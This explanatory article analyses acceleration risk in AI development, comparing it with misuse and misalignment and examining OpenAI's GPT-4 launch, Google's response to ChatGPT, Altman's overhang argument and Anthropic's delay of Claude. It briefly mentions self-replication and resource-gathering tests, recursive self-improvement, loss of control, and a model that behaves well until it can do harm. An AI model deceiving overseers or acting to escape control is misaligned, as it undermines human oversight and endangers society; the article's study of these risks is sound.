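# Acceleration risk in AI development and how it differs from misuse and misalignment

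## What acceleration risk is and how it differs from misuse and misalignment

Acceleration risk is the danger that an AI developer's work speeds up AI progress, or the race driving it, so much that safeguards can't keep up. These safeguards are the methods for making a system behave as intended (known as alignment), testing, security, oversight and law that must be ready before a capability is safe to have. OpenAI gave the term this meaning in March 2023, in a document that accompanied its language model GPT-4.

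Most discussion of the dangers of AI centres on two other risks: misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Acceleration risk can come from a system that works as designed and harms nobody who uses it, so it is harder to test for and to blame on anyone.

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. People in the field call these systems and the companies that build them the frontier. A company makes a model by training it, which means running vast amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips while software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. The company then tests the model and may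 release it, usually as a chatbot or as a paid service on which other firms build products. Whether or not it releases the model, the company can also use it for its own research. Releasing a model and using it for research can each change how soon the next model arrives.

### The definition of 2023

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and known dangers. Section 2.12 of OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, titled "Acceleration", discusses racing dynamics, the pressure on competitors to move faster or take less care because others might. OpenAI feared that this pressure would lead to "a decline in safety standards, the diffusion of bad norms, and accelerated AI timelines", and it called all of this acceleration risk.

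A decline in safety standards happens inside a company. A developer that had planned six months of testing might settle for two because a competitor has announced a launch date. Bad norms spread between companies and tend to last longer. Once a respected developer has released a model without describing its tests, the next can do the same and call it ordinary practice. Timelines are estimates of how long AI will take to reach a given level of capability. Shorter timelines do damage even if every company keeps its standards, because the world needs safeguards sooner. Safety researchers and legislators who had counted on ten years to prepare may find that they have six.

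OpenAI was worried about acceleration before GPT-4. Its Charter, the statement of principles it quoted in a footnote, warns that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. If a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with that project and start helping it. By 2023 the company was also trying to measure the problem, and asked forecasters how changes to the launch of GPT-4 would affect acceleration.

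The 2023 definition almost entirely omits AI systems that do AI research, a cause of acceleration that later became central. In its section on the economy, OpenAI called it plausible that AI would speed up the development of better AI systems, and referred readers to the section on acceleration. That section discusses rivals, norms and foreign demand, but not AI systems that do AI research. The broader definition at the head of this section includes them. It also makes explicit that faster progress is dangerous to the extent that safeguards fail to keep up with it, which the 2023 wording only implies.

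### How one developer speeds up the field

The most familiar route to acceleration is competition. When a product succeeds, competitors see what they stand to lose, and investors and governments see what they might gain by backing a competitor. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would affect international stability mainly by raising demand for competing products in other countries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) explains how competition affects safety. A company that trims its testing improves its own prospects and worsens those of its competitors, which puts pressure on them to trim theirs. If they all do so, their relative positions barely change, but each spends less on safety than it would have liked.

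The spread of know-how can speed up AI development even when a developer feels no pressure to compete. Explicit knowledge spreads through papers and published code, while tacit skills move with researchers when they change jobs. OpenAI listed the transfer of tacit knowledge between scientists among the factors that can speed up AI development. Learning that a method works at scale also helps, even if its inventor has kept every detail secret, because a research director can then commit money and chips with far less doubt. In November 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended redacting parts of an outside study of the company's research, partly because publication risked handing out "a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat carried his post in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also cited commercial sensitivity, and an outsider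 cannot easily tell how much each reason counted.

The remaining route needs no rival at all. A developer can use its AI systems to do AI research, and so shorten the time to its own next model. AI-driven acceleration is the part of a rise in the speed of progress that comes from this. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company reported that its engineers on average shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. Volume of code is a poor measure of progress, but an independent estimate points the same way: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of benchmarks had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

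If the process went far enough, it would become recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that this could be fast because a company could run many copies of an automated researcher at once, day and night, for as long as it had the computing power. The paper also acknowledges that the evidence for such scenarios is limited, and that shortages of computing power and difficulty fitting AI into existing work could reduce the effect.

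Different kinds of restraint affect these routes. A company that holds back a finished model keeps competitors from reacting to the product and conceals at least part of what it has learned. But its staff can still use the model every day, so withholding a release does little to slow AI-driven acceleration. A company that uses its model only in-house may get further ahead of its competitors until they learn of its lead and try to catch up.

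### The three risks compared

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, while in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. (They use "knowingly" broadly, to include a bias that training has instilled like an instinct.) Acceleration has no adversary in this sense. The table compares the risks, and its remedies for misuse and misalignment follow Shah and colleagues.

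| | Misuse | Misalignment | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who or what causes the harm** | A person with harmful aims | An AI system with aims its makers did not intend | Developers who hurry, often for reasons that look sound to each of them |
| **What fails** | Refusals, access limits, monitoring or security | Training and oversight | Timing: the capability arrives before the safeguards |
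| **Who bears it** | The targets of an attack, and bystanders | Users, the developer, and anyone the system can affect | Society at large, including people who never touch the system that set the pace |
| **Which remedy works** | Vetting users, training models to refuse, guarding models against theft | Better oversight and training, plus limits on what a misaligned system can reach | Faster work on safeguards, agreed limits on pace, rules that bind all competitors |

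Reducing one of these risks can increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since an AI system that reliably serves human purposes can serve a malicious one. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. The same reasoning extends to acceleration. A model that follows its makers' instructions more faithfully is also a better research assistant, so progress against misalignment may speed up work on the next model.

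Acceleration risk differs from misuse and misalignment because a model can create it even while refusing every harmful request and doing exactly what its makers intended. If a company releases such a model, a rival that sees the sales figures may launch its own model sooner and drop part of its testing. The company's engineers may also use the model to finish its successor in half the time, before anyone has worked out how to test that successor.

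The test is better at ruling out other risks than at identifying acceleration risk. A model that behaved perfectly could also cause mass unemployment or concentrate power in the company that owned it. For these cases, it helps to ask whether the danger would shrink if the same capability arrived some years later, while work on safeguards continued. Acceleration is part of the problem when workers lose their jobs faster than they can retrain, because a delay would help them. It explains little of the danger when one company would end up with unaccountable power whether the capability arrived in 2028 or in 2038.

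The test also doesn't identify the final harm. If the rival that skipped its tests releases a model that helps someone build a weapon, the last step is misuse of the rival's product. The first company's contribution is still acceleration risk, because that term describes where the danger began.

### Overlap, and how to count the same harm twice

Speed raises the odds of both misuse and misalignment. In Grey and Segerie's account, racing makes it more likely that powerful capabilities reach malicious people before security is in place. It also cuts the time for alignment research and testing, so a model with hidden faults is more likely to reach the public. AI that does AI research might deliver the means of attack before the means of defence, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, and safety work may be harder to speed up than capability work because safety is harder to measure. An automated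 researcher can tell at once whether a change has raised a test score, but it takes much longer to find out whether the change has made a model more honest.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people, 11 of them current or former staff of frontier companies. The idea that automated AI research would amplify all other AI risks came up in 18 of the transcripts. "It just speeds up other threat models", one participant said. Only two participants clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement. With so few interviews, the counts are weak evidence of opinion in the field as a whole, but they show that seeing acceleration as an amplifier of other risks comes naturally to people close to the work.

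Listing acceleration as a separate risk alongside misuse and misalignment can count the same harm twice. Suppose, for illustration, that at a moderate pace of progress the chance of a catastrophe over some period is 2 per cent from misuse and 3 per cent from misalignment, and that at a fast pace these figures rise to 3 and 5 per cent. If the two events never coincide, the total rises from 5 to 8 per cent, so speed accounts for 3 points. An assessor who then adds a separate 3 points for acceleration gets 11 per cent, counting the increase twice. She can avoid this in two ways. She can classify the harms by their last step, as 3 per cent misuse and 5 per cent misalignment, and note that speed explains 3 of the 8 points. Or she can list the moderate-pace figures of 2 and 3 per cent and add 3 points for speed.

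### Where published classifications put it

The idea that a technology can cause harm without misuse or malfunction is older than the term "acceleration risk". In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either a person abusing the technology or a system behaving in an unintended way. They proposed adding a structural perspective, to study how technology changes the incentives of everyone involved and how those incentives shape the technology. One of their examples is the view that European railways helped to bring on the First World War. On this view, interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, although the trains ran as they should and nobody misused them.

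Another of their cases, which is closer to AI development, is an apparent accident caused in large part by haste. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

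Acceleration risk fits the structural perspective in most respects but conflicts with one of its assumptions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, a change in one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. The 2023 definition makes sense only if one developer's behaviour does matter. If OpenAI had believed that it couldn't affect the speed of the race, it would have had no reason to ask forecasters about the timing of a launch. How much a single company can change the pace is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on whether the company is a leader with a new kind of product or a follower with a copy of an old one.

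The structural label has also drawn criticism. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries, and that some structural risks overlap with misuse and accidents. Rohin Shah, lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, remarked in the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The label might therefore obscure the responsibility of a company that knowingly sets off a race.

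Shah and colleagues divide the field into misuse, misalignment, mistakes (harm that the AI system did not know it would cause) and structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or AI systems with no single one at fault. These areas overlap and do not cover everything. The paper leaves out structural risks, which would include racing, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that a developer can do little to create alone. But acceleration is also among the paper's background assumptions. The researchers find it plausible that automated research will keep speeding itself up and leave "very little calendar time" in which to notice and react to problems, and they conclude that AI systems may have to take over more of the safety work. Google DeepMind thus plans for acceleration as a condition under which it must manage misuse and misalignment, and leaves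 preventing it to others.

Grey and Segerie classify acceleration risk in yet another way. Their main categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which emerge as AI becomes part of social and economic systems. They treat race dynamics as a "risk amplifier" outside these categories, along with accidents, corporate indifference, failures of collective action and the unpredictability of progress. They contrast AI with the pharmaceutical industry, where companies compete hard and gain a great deal by reaching the market early, but a race to the bottom on safety is rare because regulators demand extensive trials and courts punish negligence. If the comparison holds, competition alone does not make poor safety inevitable, and what AI lacks is a minimum safety standard for all developers.

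### A risk or a multiplier of risks

Whether acceleration is classed as a risk or a multiplier affects who has to do what. A company that lists it as a risk can assign someone to assess it, set a limit, and delay a launch that exceeds the limit. OpenAI treated acceleration this way in 2023 and gave it as one reason for spending six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. When acceleration is classed as a multiplier, nobody is assigned to manage it, and it is only a factor in other people's estimates of misuse or misalignment.

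That is a particular weakness when a company assesses its models one at a time. Suppose the assessors find little scope for misuse in a new model and no sign of misalignment. Applying a multiplier to these two small risks still gives a small risk, so the model passes. But the release mostly multiplies the dangers of models that rivals will now hurry to finish, which the assessment doesn't cover.

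The multiplier view is better for estimating total risk. If the underlying dangers were close to zero, speed would add little to them. With a reliable solution to misalignment, for example, a fast race would be much less dangerous on that count. However, the multiplier view misses some harms of a race that involve neither misuse nor misalignment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three dangers for a country that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of AI altogether. Loss of control is a form of misalignment that haste makes more likely. But a war could begin because one state fears that another is about to gain a decisive lead, even if no AI system is misaligned or has been misused. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could overcome the countermeasures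 that protect a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues reply that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

The most workable position is to treat acceleration as a separate cause that a developer can be responsible for, and to count its effects under the harms it makes more likely. Acceleration then needs its own entry in the total risk only for harms that no other entry covers, such as a war over a shifting balance of power.

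### A worked example: the unprotected gap

Some simple arithmetic shows why the speed of progress alone does not settle how large the danger is. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a critical capability, say the ability to break into most computer networks without help, lies 40 units of progress away, and that AI advances by 10 units a year. The capability arrives in 4 years. The safeguards against it need 5 years of work. For 1 year the capability exists without them. If *D* is the distance, *v* the speed and *S* the time that safeguards need, then

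unprotected gap = *S* − *D*/*v*

If capability research becomes 25 per cent faster, AI advances by 12.5 units a year and the capability arrives after 3.2 years. The effect on the gap depends on the safeguards.

| | Capability arrives | Safeguards ready | Unprotected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| Capability work 25% faster, safeguards unchanged | 3.2 years | 5 years | 1.8 years |
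| All safeguard work also 25% faster | 3.2 years | 4 years | 0.8 years |
| Only half of the safeguard work 25% faster | 3.2 years | 4.5 years | 1.3 years |

In the last row, half of the original 5 years stays the same, and the other 2.5 years shrink to 2. This is probably the most realistic of the three faster cases, because AI can help write tests and search for faults, but legislatures still have to hold sessions and institutions adapt at their own speed.

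The outcome depends on how fast safeguard work moves relative to capability work. If both move 25 per cent faster, the capability arrives sooner but the gap shortens. If only capability work is certain to speed up by 25 per cent, four fifths of the safeguard work would have to speed up by the same amount to hold the gap at 1 year. To close the gap, all of the safeguard work would have to go about 56 per cent faster, or, if only half of it can speed up, that half would have to go about 3.6 times as fast. If 2.5 years of the safeguard work cannot be shortened, speeding up the rest cannot close the gap once capability work exceeds 16 units a year.

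The example assumes that safeguards are either ready or useless, but real ones are built up gradually and give partial protection along the way. It assumes that all the safeguard work can begin today, when some of it requires access to models that do not exist yet. It also treats the arrival of a capability as the moment of danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same comparison more generally, between the time from one consequential change to the next and the time an adequate response takes, and cautions against reading too much into a mismatch. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold back deployment until further controls are ready. The mismatch then leaves no gap in protection, provided that the developer does hold back and nobody steals the model in the meantime.

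Nobody knows the true rates at which AI capabilities and safeguards are improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, finds that capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated and that techniques for managing the risks are improving but insufficient. This is evidence that safeguards currently lag behind capabilities, but the report gives no rate of improvement for either, and its contributors disagree about how quickly capabilities will improve and whether safeguards will prove adequate.

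The assumption most likely to mislead is that AI progresses at a constant speed. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, progress may be slow for a time and then speed up sharply, and the last months before a threshold may be far more dangerous than the first. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an 18-month period in which this happens, with developers devoting half of their computing power to capability research and 5 per cent to safety. The hazard, meaning the rate of catastrophe at a given moment, rises from 0.0047 a month (roughly a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe in a month) to 1.20 (about 70 per cent), even after allowing for what safety research has learned. These figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on a rate of safety progress fitted to one of its scenarios, so they illustrate how the risk could grow but do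 not measure it. If the risk does grow this way, a six-month gap near the end is far worse than one near the beginning.

In this kind of model, slower development is not always safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats hazards as adding up over time, so spending longer in a dangerous range of capability means more months of exposure. Meanwhile, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard at every later level of capability. A delay reduces total risk only if the knowledge gained in the extra months lowers risk by more than the added exposure raises it, which depends on how much safety research developers do while they wait.

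## OpenAI and the launch of GPT-4, 2022–2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until 14 March 2023, a launch reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023). The company delayed the release partly out of concern about acceleration, since it did not want to hurry its competitors. During the delay, on 30 November 2022, it released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on an older and weaker model, and that release alarmed the largest of those competitors.

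### Six months of safety work, or eight

OpenAI spent six months on safety work before the launch, partly because of acceleration risk, but most of that work dealt with other dangers. Starting in August 2022, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to disinformation, to look for faults in the model. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves to new servers and gather resources without help, and found them ineffective at it. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and reported that it was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer disallowed ones.

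Only the delay could slow competitors, by postponing when they saw what GPT-4 could do. OpenAI could also use those months for testing, and it gave no estimate of how long testing alone would have taken. If testing would have taken six months anyway, OpenAI lost no sales by trying to avoid adding to the race, but if four months would have been enough, it gave up two months of sales.

The length of OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4 before launch is uncertain. The first version of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, gives the period as "eight months". The current card gives six, with a new footnote explaining that some safety work began earlier, such as tests on versions of the model saved partway through training. About seven months passed between the end of training and the launch, so the two figures may reflect different starting points. The card does not explain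 the change.

### What the forecasters predicted

The forecasters OpenAI consulted about the launch were experts in prediction, not necessarily in AI, and the company judged their expertise by their measured record in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch's timing, its publicity and the way the model was sold would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk.

The method compares forecasts for different launch plans. In an invented example, a forecaster might see a 60 per cent chance that a competitor releases a comparable model by the end of 2023 if GPT-4 comes out in March, and a 45 per cent chance if it comes out in September. The difference of 15 percentage points is the estimated effect of waiting. Nobody can fully check that estimate, because only one of the launches takes place. A good track record shows that a forecaster's 60 per cent predictions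 come true about 60 per cent of the time, but it is weaker evidence that the forecaster can judge the difference between two plans.

The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. OpenAI named two of them, which were delaying the launch by a further six months, to about September 2023, and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3, its 2020 model. OpenAI had also asked about how the model was sold, but it reported no result for that.

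It also left out the number of forecasters, the questions, the indicators and the size of the predicted effects. The size is the most important omission, because without it a reader cannot tell whether the forecasters expected a six-month wait to delay the race by a week or by most of a year. The indicators matter too, because a count of rival launches would measure speed but not show whether those rivals had cut their testing.

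OpenAI launched in March without the further delay and gave no reason in the card for rejecting it. The company may have thought the predicted benefit was too small, decided that the gains from releasing outweighed it, or been unwilling to lose the income. Its published material is consistent with all three explanations. OpenAI described its forecasting method as "still experimental" and promised to work on more reliable estimates. It also deserves some credit for publishing a prediction that counted against its own launch date.

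OpenAI's finding about foreign demand for competing products came from a separate evaluation of GPT-4's effect on international stability. That evaluation also produced a long list of structural factors that can speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and existing export control agreements. The export controls are surprising, since governments often use them to slow other countries down. OpenAI did not explain why they were on the list, but a government that cannot buy advanced chips abroad has a stronger reason to pay for its own. If the finding about demand is right, delaying the launch would mostly postpone the effect, because foreign customers and governments would want competing products whenever they saw what GPT-4 could do.

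### Google's reaction to ChatGPT

Google's response offers the best available check on OpenAI's concern, because much of it is on record. In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and saw ChatGPT as a threat to its search business, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (22 December 2022). 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had "upended" the work of numerous groups and that the company was reassigning teams to build and release AI products. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reported that Google also asked its founders for help, and that they met executives to discuss AI strategy.

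On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out, Pichai announced a chatbot called Bard. It ran on LaMDA, an existing Google language model, Fortune (2023) reported. Google had given its team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz, which drew on Wired magazine's interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told Wired that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast".

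These reports leave little doubt that ChatGPT prompted the reorganisation, since several newsrooms described it, some within weeks, and a named executive later spoke openly about the effort. Google probably also released a chatbot earlier than it otherwise would have, but this is an inference, because nobody knows what Google would have done without ChatGPT. Google also faced other pressures. *What Google's AI Catch-Up Reveals*, Peers's column on Bard's unveiling, places the event in the context of weeks of excitement about ChatGPT and news coverage of Microsoft's plans to build the technology into its Bing search engine and Word. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, so the pressure from its plans also came partly from OpenAI, but not from the chatbot's release alone.

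The evidence that Google lowered its safety standards is much weaker. The introduction to Wired's account, *Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI* (2025), lists "lowering some guardrails" among the company's responses, along with late nights and layoffs. The phrase suggests the decline in standards that OpenAI had feared, but it does not show which precautions Google dropped or whether anyone was harmed.

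It is also unclear whether ChatGPT sped up research at first. Google rushed to release Bard, but Bard ran on an existing model, and moving researchers onto products can even slow basic research for a while. In the longer term, ChatGPT probably did speed up research. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google planned to put generative AI within months into every service with more than a billion users, and that commitment gave Google a strong reason to pay for better models.

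This all happened before GPT-4 came out. It supports the general claim that one company's successful release can make a competitor hurry, but it doesn't test the forecasts about GPT-4. Google had already reorganised by March 2023, so the launch of GPT-4 may have added less to the race than it would have in a calmer market. Delaying GPT-4 further might also have achieved less than the forecasters expected, depending on how much of Google's reaction they had taken into account.

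ChatGPT probably also explains OpenAI's doubts about quiet publicity. The company wrote that "recent deployments" had shown that quiet publicity has limited effect, especially when a product offers new capabilities that people can easily try. It did not name the deployments, but ChatGPT fits the description, and according to The Decoder its success surprised even OpenAI. A company that avoids a launch event still cannot stop millions of users from showing one another what a free chatbot can do. The delay was therefore the more promising of the two changes that OpenAI reported from the forecasts, but OpenAI rejected it without explanation.

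### Releasing in order to learn

OpenAI released its models mainly because it learned from doing so. It practises iterative deployment, releasing increasingly capable models one after another and using its experience with each to make the next one safer. The fullest defence of this approach from the period is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published on 24 February 2023. Altman argued that a gradual transition gives the public, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes are still fairly low. He also wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right", which might happen if a very powerful system appeared without weaker ones before it.

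OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and used them to train GPT-4 to make fewer things up. It could not have gathered this material without releasing a chatbot. On OpenAI's own tests for invented facts, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI did not isolate how much of the gain came from the flagged answers, and a larger model would probably have scored higher anyway.

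ChatGPT's release provided lessons for improving safeguards but also alarmed Google, so iterative deployment brings some progress on safeguards along with some acceleration. It is worthwhile only if the lessons improve safeguards more than the loss of preparation time weakens them. Altman accepted a version of this condition when he wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. OpenAI published no measurement of that ratio for ChatGPT.

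Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, had commented on a draft of the essay and published his remarks in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. Soares expects sharp jumps in what AI can do and doubts that releasing weak systems will smooth them out. If a model suddenly gains a dangerous ability, years of public experience with harmless earlier models may not prepare people well for it. He also points out that researchers can learn from existing models by studying their internal workings, without releasing them to the public.

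The disagreement depends largely on whether the dangers of future systems will first appear in milder form. Invented facts did appear that way, and users found many of them. But if a model behaves well until it has the power to do harm, even a large number of users would have little to report.

### The overhang argument

Altman's essay also contains an argument that AGI may be safer if it arrives early. Altman distinguishes the date at which AGI arrives from the speed of the takeoff, the step from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff, partly because an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is available computing power that developers have not yet applied to AI and that could make progress jump. Participants in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI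 and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quoted the passage and disputed it.

The argument assumes that chips will keep improving steadily. If developers build AGI as soon as they can, it will take nearly all the computing power they can obtain. Few organisations will be able to afford it, which should make agreement among them easier, and each large improvement will have to wait for more chips. If AI research instead stops for ten years while chip-making continues, AGI might need only a small cluster of machines or even a laptop when research resumes, as one LessWrong participant explained. Many more groups could then build it and quickly make it far more powerful with hardware already on sale. Researchers and governments would have little time to react.

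As a hypothetical example, if the computing power available to a developer doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years. With continuous research, developers would work through that growth gradually and could study each generation of models along the way. After a ten-year halt, they could make the whole 32-fold jump at once.

On the same assumption, computing power grows by only about 19 per cent in six months, so the overhang argument is a weak reason for refusing the further delay the forecasters had considered. It is weaker still because holding back a finished model does not stop research. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4 from the public until September and used its chips for experiments in the meantime. The argument applies much more to long halts in AI research than to the date of a product launch.

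One participant in the LessWrong discussion questioned whether an early arrival would leave less of an overhang. In 2023 developers were still far from using all the computing power they could have bought. If AGI had arrived then, its developers could have scaled it up quickly by buying the rest. On this view an overhang already existed, and a few more years of steady work might have used it up. The reply is that the danger comes from stopping while chips improve, not from continuous work that takes longer. This version of the argument is easier to defend, but it no longer favours short timelines as such.

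Another objection is that Altman's claim about short timelines making agreement easier depends on how the timelines become short. One participant thought that ChatGPT had shortened timelines but also made agreement harder by greatly intensifying the race. Google's code red supports this view, at least for the early months of 2023.

Others doubted Altman's sincerity. One critic cited his later efforts to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would add to the world's computing power, as a sign that the overhang argument was an after-the-fact justification. The plan does not strictly contradict the argument, since chips that developers use immediately leave no overhang. A self-serving argument can also be sound, though readers have reason to check it more carefully.

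The most direct conflict is between Altman's February essay and OpenAI's own system card. Altman wrote that short timelines were part of the safest combination. Eighteen days later, the company treated faster timelines as a danger and as part of its reason for delaying GPT-4. A company can hold both views if it welcomes short timelines that result from careful, continuous work and fears those that result from a race. But it then needs a way to tell which kind of acceleration a given launch will cause. The forecasts were an attempt to find out, and their only reported results pointed towards waiting and less publicity.

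Soares argued in his reply that if progress in capabilities stopped, alignment researchers would still have many years' worth of work to do on existing models. Altman held that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. A long pause builds up the overhang in either case. If Soares is right, it also builds up safety knowledge and may well be worth it, but if safety research soon stalls without stronger models to study, the pause produces little else.

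### A promise for the last stage

Altman wrote in his essay that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", and that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power used for new models. He did not discuss the fact that such a limit would leave an overhang unless chip production also slowed.

OpenAI made a firmer commitment in its Charter, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival close to AGI, but only if the rival shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The clause did not obviously apply to Google in early 2023, when the two companies were competing over chatbots and neither had announced that AGI was close. OpenAI also stated in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of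 AI capabilities to have any effect on how AGI changes society. This committed it to staying near the cutting edge until the point when it might have to stop competing. The clause may no longer be current policy, since the blog post *Their principles* contrasts it with a newer statement of OpenAI's principles.

For the years before that moment, Altman promised that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of releasing models, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. Soares had found this sentence too vague in the draft and asked Altman to spell it out, but the only change in the published version was to specify that the plans were those "around continuous deployment". OpenAI could have made the promise concrete by using the forecasting exercise to set a level of predicted acceleration above which a launch would have to wait, but it published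 no such level.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared the company's position to that of an imaginary oil producer that has no regrets about the oil it has pumped and no plans to stop, but expects to handle climate change superbly at some unspecified later date. He worried that even a sincere company would be tempted to keep waiting for conclusive proof of a crisis, and that the proof would never come. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, since the company had delayed GPT-4 and given acceleration as a reason. But it does show the weakness of promising to slow down without saying what would prompt the slowdown.

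The pressure continued in the following years. In December 2025, Altman declared a code red of his own over the rise of Google's Gemini models, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

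## Anthropic and the chatbot it held back, 2022–2024

In the summer of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models. Anthropic, a startup of roughly 50 people founded the year before by former OpenAI researchers, had trained a chatbot called Claude and decided not to release it. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since presented the delay as an attempt to avoid starting a race.

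Accounts differ slightly on when Anthropic trained the first version of Claude. In *Core views on AI safety*, a strategy essay dated 8 March 2023, the company wrote that it had done so in the spring of 2022. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, wrote that the training had just finished in the summer, when Amodei had to decide what to do with the model. Developers usually train a chatbot in several stages, so both dates may be right. Perrigo also reported that Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Anthropic gave no test scores for this version in its essay, so it is hard to judge how it would have compared with ChatGPT. By 8 March 2023 the company had begun to deploy Claude, and it announced the model on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

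### What Anthropic said in 2023 and later

In March 2023, Anthropic explained in two sentences that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. The mention of the gap suggests Anthropic was concerned about speed, because a release changes the race less when the public already has something similar. Just before this explanation, Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in capabilities and aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". But it did not say outright that it had held Claude back to prevent a race. Even this early explanation was retrospective, since Anthropic wrote it after ChatGPT had transformed the market.

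Amodei was more direct in later years, comparing the decision in 2024 to the prisoner's dilemma, according to *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024). In this problem from game theory, two prisoners must each decide whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both fare worse if both betray than if both stay silent. On this reading, Anthropic stayed silent by holding back its chatbot, and OpenAI took the reward by launching ChatGPT. The comparison is loose, because the prisoners choose once and without knowing what the other has done. Anthropic could watch the market and release Claude after a competitor moved, so it had less to lose by holding back than a prisoner has by staying silent.

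In February 2026, Amodei gave his fullest account of the decision on a podcast that NDTV reported on. He said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. After someone else released a model, he said, the company concluded that the arms race had begun and that it could release its own. He called the episode a "one-time overhang", apparently meaning a temporary lead that Anthropic left unused. This differs from Altman's compute overhang, which is a stock of idle computing power.

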